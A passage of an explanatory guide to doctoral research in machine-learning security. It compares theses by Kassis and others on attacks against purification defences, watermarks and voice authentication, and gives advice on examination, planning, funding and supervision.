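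Kassis and his co-authors also found faults in all the earlier programs for computing that gradient. Most earlier studies had purified each attacked image only once. Kassis and his co-authors purified each image ten times and counted the attack as successful if the classifier got any copy wrong, a rule that suits an attacker who can resubmit the same image. They also proposed a stronger defence that uses the majority result across the copies, so an attack that fools the classifier on only two of the ten copies fails.

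The table shows results for the purification method DiffPure on CIFAR-10. The first three rows use *DiffAttack* (2023), an attack designed to defeat purification, with a budget of 8/255.

| Test | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| Earlier gradient code, any wrong copy counts | 33.8% |
| Corrected gradient code, any wrong copy counts | 15.6% |
| Corrected code, majority of 10 copies decides | 39.5% |
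| New attack limited by visible difference, majority of 128 copies decides | 3.1% |

The new attack adapts a search technique from the watermark project, so the two chapters share a method as well as a theme. The fourth project is about how analyzing assumptions can help build systems that stay robust under rigorous testing. It may be the work on strengthening purification with backdoors listed on Kassis's website.

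Almost any failure can be described afterwards as a violated assumption, so his central claim is informative only if the assumption predicts which systems will fail. Purification had looked robust partly because of faulty code and single runs, which were mistakes in the tests rather than false beliefs about natural images. The proof describes what the attack optimises but doesn't guarantee that the attack succeeds, and majority voting still preserved 39.5% accuracy within the usual budget.

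Kassis goes further, writing that whole classes of mechanisms fail regardless of how anyone builds them. Results from fourteen detectors can't establish this. His watermark paper supports the claim by arguing, through elimination, that a watermark that survives ordinary editing has to be in one particular kind of image property, where an attacker can disturb it. *Sequential Semantic-Non-Semantic Watermarking* (2026) proposes a watermark designed to resist his attack. If it also survives an attack adapted to it, the class that fails is smaller than he claims.

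### Other ways to organise a thesis

| Candidate and university | Organised by | Main parts |
|---|---|---|
| Xu, Radboud | When the attacker acts | Evasion; backdoors |
| Montaruli, EURECOM | Application | Phishing pages, malicious software packages, macOS malware, trust scores for open-source software |
| Lin, Sydney | Time that testing and training take | Jailbreaks that transfer; faster adversarial training |
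| Abad Rocamora, EPFL | Kind of input | Attack, defence and certificate for changed characters |

Xu devotes two chapters to attacks on trained models and three to attacks during training. This split makes it easy to see what each attacker can access, and every chapter has its own threat model. It also gives Xu a reason to exclude some attacks, such as model stealing, which may require physical access to a device. Xu also connects the chapters by using adversarial perturbations, the technique behind evasion attacks, to detect backdoors.

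Montaruli (2025), in *Adversarial challenges and defenses in ml-driven cybersecurity systems*, gains realism by studying particular applications but reaches a looser conclusion as a result. The chapter on macOS malware covers new threats that differ from the training data, which can happen even if nobody is trying to fool that detector. The thesis as a whole concludes that machine learning brings security both opportunities and pitfalls.

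Both halves of Lin's thesis, *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks*, aim for speed, which anyone can measure by timing a test or a training run. But a faster method is an improvement only if its results are about as trustworthy as the slower one's, so each chapter needs a second measure. The measures for chatbots and image classifiers are hard to compare. Lin also finds a similar problem in both halves. Jailbreaks rely too much on peculiarities of the model they were found on, and networks memorise particular training patterns too closely.

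According to EPFL's *PhD Defense of Elias Abad Rocamorra* (2026), researchers had believed that spelling correction could easily stop attacks that change a few characters. Abad Rocamorra showed that some attacks get past it, then developed a training method and a certificate that covers inserted and deleted characters. Working on one kind of input lets a candidate study the attack, the defence and the proof together. It also narrows the conclusion, because a certificate for character changes doesn't cover a rewritten sentence.

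A student can check the structure of her thesis by removing a chapter and seeing whether the conclusion changes. Montaruli's findings on phishing would be unaffected by the loss of the macOS chapter, but without the purification chapter Kassis would lose his test of a fully informed attacker and his formal proof. Kassis's thesis has the tightest argument of the five, but a single counterexample could damage it, whereas hardly any result could contradict Montaruli's conclusion.

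The chapters don't all have to be published papers, though universities' rules differ. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Meyers, 2025), a thesis at Umeå University in Sweden, combines three published papers, one under review and two manuscripts. Meyers names each paper's co-authors, but readers can't tell from a list of names who did what. Paracha (2026), in a thesis at Birmingham City University, declares that the text separates her contribution from other people's wherever the work was joint. While everyone still remembers, the student should record who had the idea, wrote the code, ran the experiments and wrote the text for each chapter.

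### What an examiner should ask

Examinations take different forms even in the same field. The University of Waterloo (2026) scheduled a three-hour online defence for Kassis on 23 June, and he submitted the final version of his thesis 15 days later. At Radboud, a five-member committee that included academics from Croatia, Switzerland and China assessed Xu's manuscript before the public defence. Four questions expose most of the weaknesses in a thesis of this kind, whatever form the examination takes.

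The examiner can begin by asking why the threat model gives the attacker these limits and not others. "Earlier papers used them" is a weak answer. In the Waterloo thesis *Analyzing Adversarial Examples*, Fenaux found that researchers had rarely defined attackers' knowledge formally, which made their threat models hard to compare. A strong answer for the voice project would be: "Banks block callers after a few failures and expect a reply within seconds. We allowed six attempts, and our attack took four seconds on average." The examiner should then ask what the attacker already has. In this case, he has recordings of the victim and may also need the victim's PIN to use a banking app.

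A candidate who changes the limits on an attack between experiments has to justify the change. A good summary of the purification results gives both accuracy figures, 39.5% within the pixel budget and 3.1% with changes limited by visible difference, and explains why real attackers needn't respect the budget. Writing only "Our attack reduces accuracy to almost zero" would be a weak summary because it leaves out the first figure and the change in limits.

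The examiner also has to find out whether anyone attacked the defence with full knowledge of it. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) tested defences for AI agents that view web-shop pages as images. With simple image compression as the defence, accuracy under attack was 40.0% when the attacker didn't know about it and 8.3% when the attacker did. The test used only 60 pages, but the 95% intervals (28.3% to 51.7% and 1.7% to 16.7%) don't overlap. A candidate who reported only the 40.0% would give the examiner a weak answer.

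Many answers are correct but incomplete. *Detection-Guided Adaptive Purification with Diffusion Models for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) includes an adaptive attack but approximates the gradient because the exact one takes too much computation. It leaves out one competing defence for the same reason. On images, DiffPure's accuracy was 32.8% under an attack that used the same kind of approximation, and 17.2% under one that used the exact gradient. The audio results may therefore be too high, although nobody can infer by how much from the image results. A strong answer would be: "We ran the exact attack on a random subset, compared it with the approximation, and kept adding steps until the accuracy stopped falling."

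To find out whether a result would still hold for a new model, the examiner should ask why the attack worked. "We tested the newest version" is a weak answer, because a newer one will appear within months. A much stronger answer is "All 14 detectors rely on cues that we can identify, so a detector that relies on something else might resist the attack." The voice project left out detectors that use sensors to look for signs of a live speaker, so the candidate should name them as a possible exception.

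A new model can also change how impressive an attack looks. *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need To Defeat Image Protection Schemes* (2026) compared Kassis's watermark attack with general image models that anyone can use. On one watermark, GPT-4o did better when neither method cropped the picture. With mild cropping, Kassis's attack did better, leaving 18% of the watermarks detectable, compared with 56% for GPT-4o. The paper criticises Kassis and Hengartner for not adequately explaining why cropping helps. An examiner could reasonably ask for that explanation and for the results with and without cropping.

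The last question is whether the evidence supports the claim about deployment. The University of Waterloo's *Watermarks offer no defense against deepfakes* reports that the attack worked more than 50% of the time, which is a serious weakness but doesn't justify the headline. Suppose a detector recognises 99% of untouched watermarked pictures and 43% of attacked ones. If one uploader in ten uses the attack, the detector still catches about 93% of the pictures. If all of them do, it catches 43%. "Watermarks are useless" is therefore a weaker answer than "A missing watermark can't prove that a picture is real, but a platform may still catch many careless users."

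### A four-year plan

The plan below is for the earlier spam project, a study of how often a filter has to be retrained to stay ahead of a spammer. The student has already chosen the question and run a short pilot.

| Months | Work | Continue if | Otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–6 | Rebuild a known filter and attack; search for new words after retraining | The spammer still finds words that work | Switch to the project on disclosed scoring rules |
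| 7–15 | Measure the spammer's costs at several retraining intervals, on two kinds of filter | Both show a similar relation | Limit the claim to one kind and study the difference |
| 16–27 | Explain the relation and predict the result for a third kind of filter | The prediction is roughly right | Publish the measurements without the general explanation |
| 28–38 | Design a retraining schedule and ask someone outside the project to break it | It still raises the spammer's costs | Report the failure and what caused it |
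| 39–48 | Write, revise and prepare for the examination | | Submit unfinished papers as manuscripts if the rules allow it |

The student should agree on the third column with her supervisor before she sees the results, because after a year's work both of them will be tempted to call a weak effect promising.

The plan also has to allow for slow publication. Kassis and Hengartner first posted their watermark paper in May 2024, and it appeared at a 2025 conference. Kassis and colleagues posted the purification paper in November 2024, and it appeared at NeurIPS 2025, about a year later. A project that starts in month 36 will probably not be published by month 48.

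If someone breaks the student's defence in month 33, she should first reproduce the attack and check whether it falls within her threat model. If it doesn't, her claim still holds, but she should discuss the attack and explain why she excluded it. If it does, she has to report the lower figure and rewrite the chapter around the claims that still hold. Kassis and his co-authors did this in a single paper, where they proposed majority voting as a defence, measured how much it helped and then broke it.

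If a company patches the system a student is testing, she should rerun her saved inputs to confirm the change, then give herself a fixed period, perhaps six weeks, to adapt the attack. Without a time limit, she could spend a year responding to updates. If the adapted attack works, the company has blocked particular inputs without removing the weakness. If the attack fails, she has some evidence that the repair works.

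The system a thesis attacks may also be withdrawn before the defence. Amazon's voice authentication service, Voice ID, was one of the five speaker verification systems in the 2023 study. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, closed it to new customers in May 2025 and set 20 May 2026 as the end of support, about five weeks before Kassis defended his thesis. According to AWS's *Use real-time caller authentication with Voice ID in Connect Customer*, customers would lose all access after that date. The timing isn't evidence that the attack led Amazon to withdraw the service. The chapter could still stand without Voice ID because it covered four other systems and had published code.

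Another group may publish the same finding first. At about the time Kassis and his co-authors first posted their paper, Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *DiffHammer* that testing a single purified copy underestimates the risk from resubmission. In the published version of their paper, Kassis and his co-authors credit *DiffHammer*, rerun its attack with corrected gradients and report that accuracy falls from 22.7% to 10.2%. A student whose finding has already been published should look for a disagreement or an error before abandoning the project. If she finds neither, she can cite the other paper and move on to the next question in her plan.

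### Supervision, funding and computing

A supervisor in this field needs to know how defences fail, but the student may also need someone who understands the application or the mathematics. Kassis had one supervisor, Urs Hengartner, and the purification paper had a third author, Yaoliang Yu. Xu had a supervisor and a co-supervisor. Before joining a group, an applicant should ask who will try to break her defences and how often she will meet that person.

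Research funding often comes from several sources. A grant from Canada's research council for science and engineering supported the purification paper. The Knut and Alice Wallenberg Foundation and a Swedish government programme partly funded Meyers. The acknowledgements in *DiffAttack* list the US National Science Foundation, the defence research agency DARPA, NASA, the Sloan Foundation, Amazon and eBay. Grants like these may pay for a project without guaranteeing a salary for four years, so the applicant should ask for written confirmation of how long her own funding will last.

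She should also ask how much computing she can use, since it can limit what she can conclude. The purification study used only 256 test images per dataset because the defence is so slow. An attack with 100 steps and 10 noisy copies per step can take 256,000 purifications for one model, each of which runs the diffusion model many times. With 256 images, the 95% interval around an accuracy of 15.6% is about 4.4 points either way. Reducing that to 2 points would take about 1,270 images, or five times the computation. The researchers also didn't test one recent defence against their new attack, for lack of time.

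Montaruli wrote the thesis for a joint industry doctorate, in which a company and a university share the supervision. SAP, the German software company, started the doctorate in October 2022 with EURECOM, the University of Cagliari and the security company Pluribus One, and Montaruli completed the thesis in December 2025. SAP wanted to test AI components in industrial use. The early work covered phishing detectors and web application firewalls, and contributed to SecML-Torch, a public software library for testing robustness.

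This arrangement can give a student realistic problems and colleagues who know how products work. The company may also want to approve publications, keep data secret or change direction when its products change. The contract should specify how long the company can delay a paper, whether the examiners can see confidential results, and who pays if the company withdraws.

Graduates can work in universities, companies or both. Kathrin Grosse passed the examination for her thesis, *Why is Machine Learning Security so hard?* (2020), at Saarland University in May 2021. According to Swiss Cyber Storm's *Kathrin Grosse*, she interned at IBM and Disney Research during her doctorate, then worked at the University of Cagliari and on the security of autonomous vehicles at EPFL before becoming a research scientist at IBM Research Zurich. Kassis has worked at IBM Research and at Pindrop, which sells voice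 security. Two careers are too few to show what usually happens, so an applicant could learn more by asking each group where all its recent students went, including those who left without a degree.
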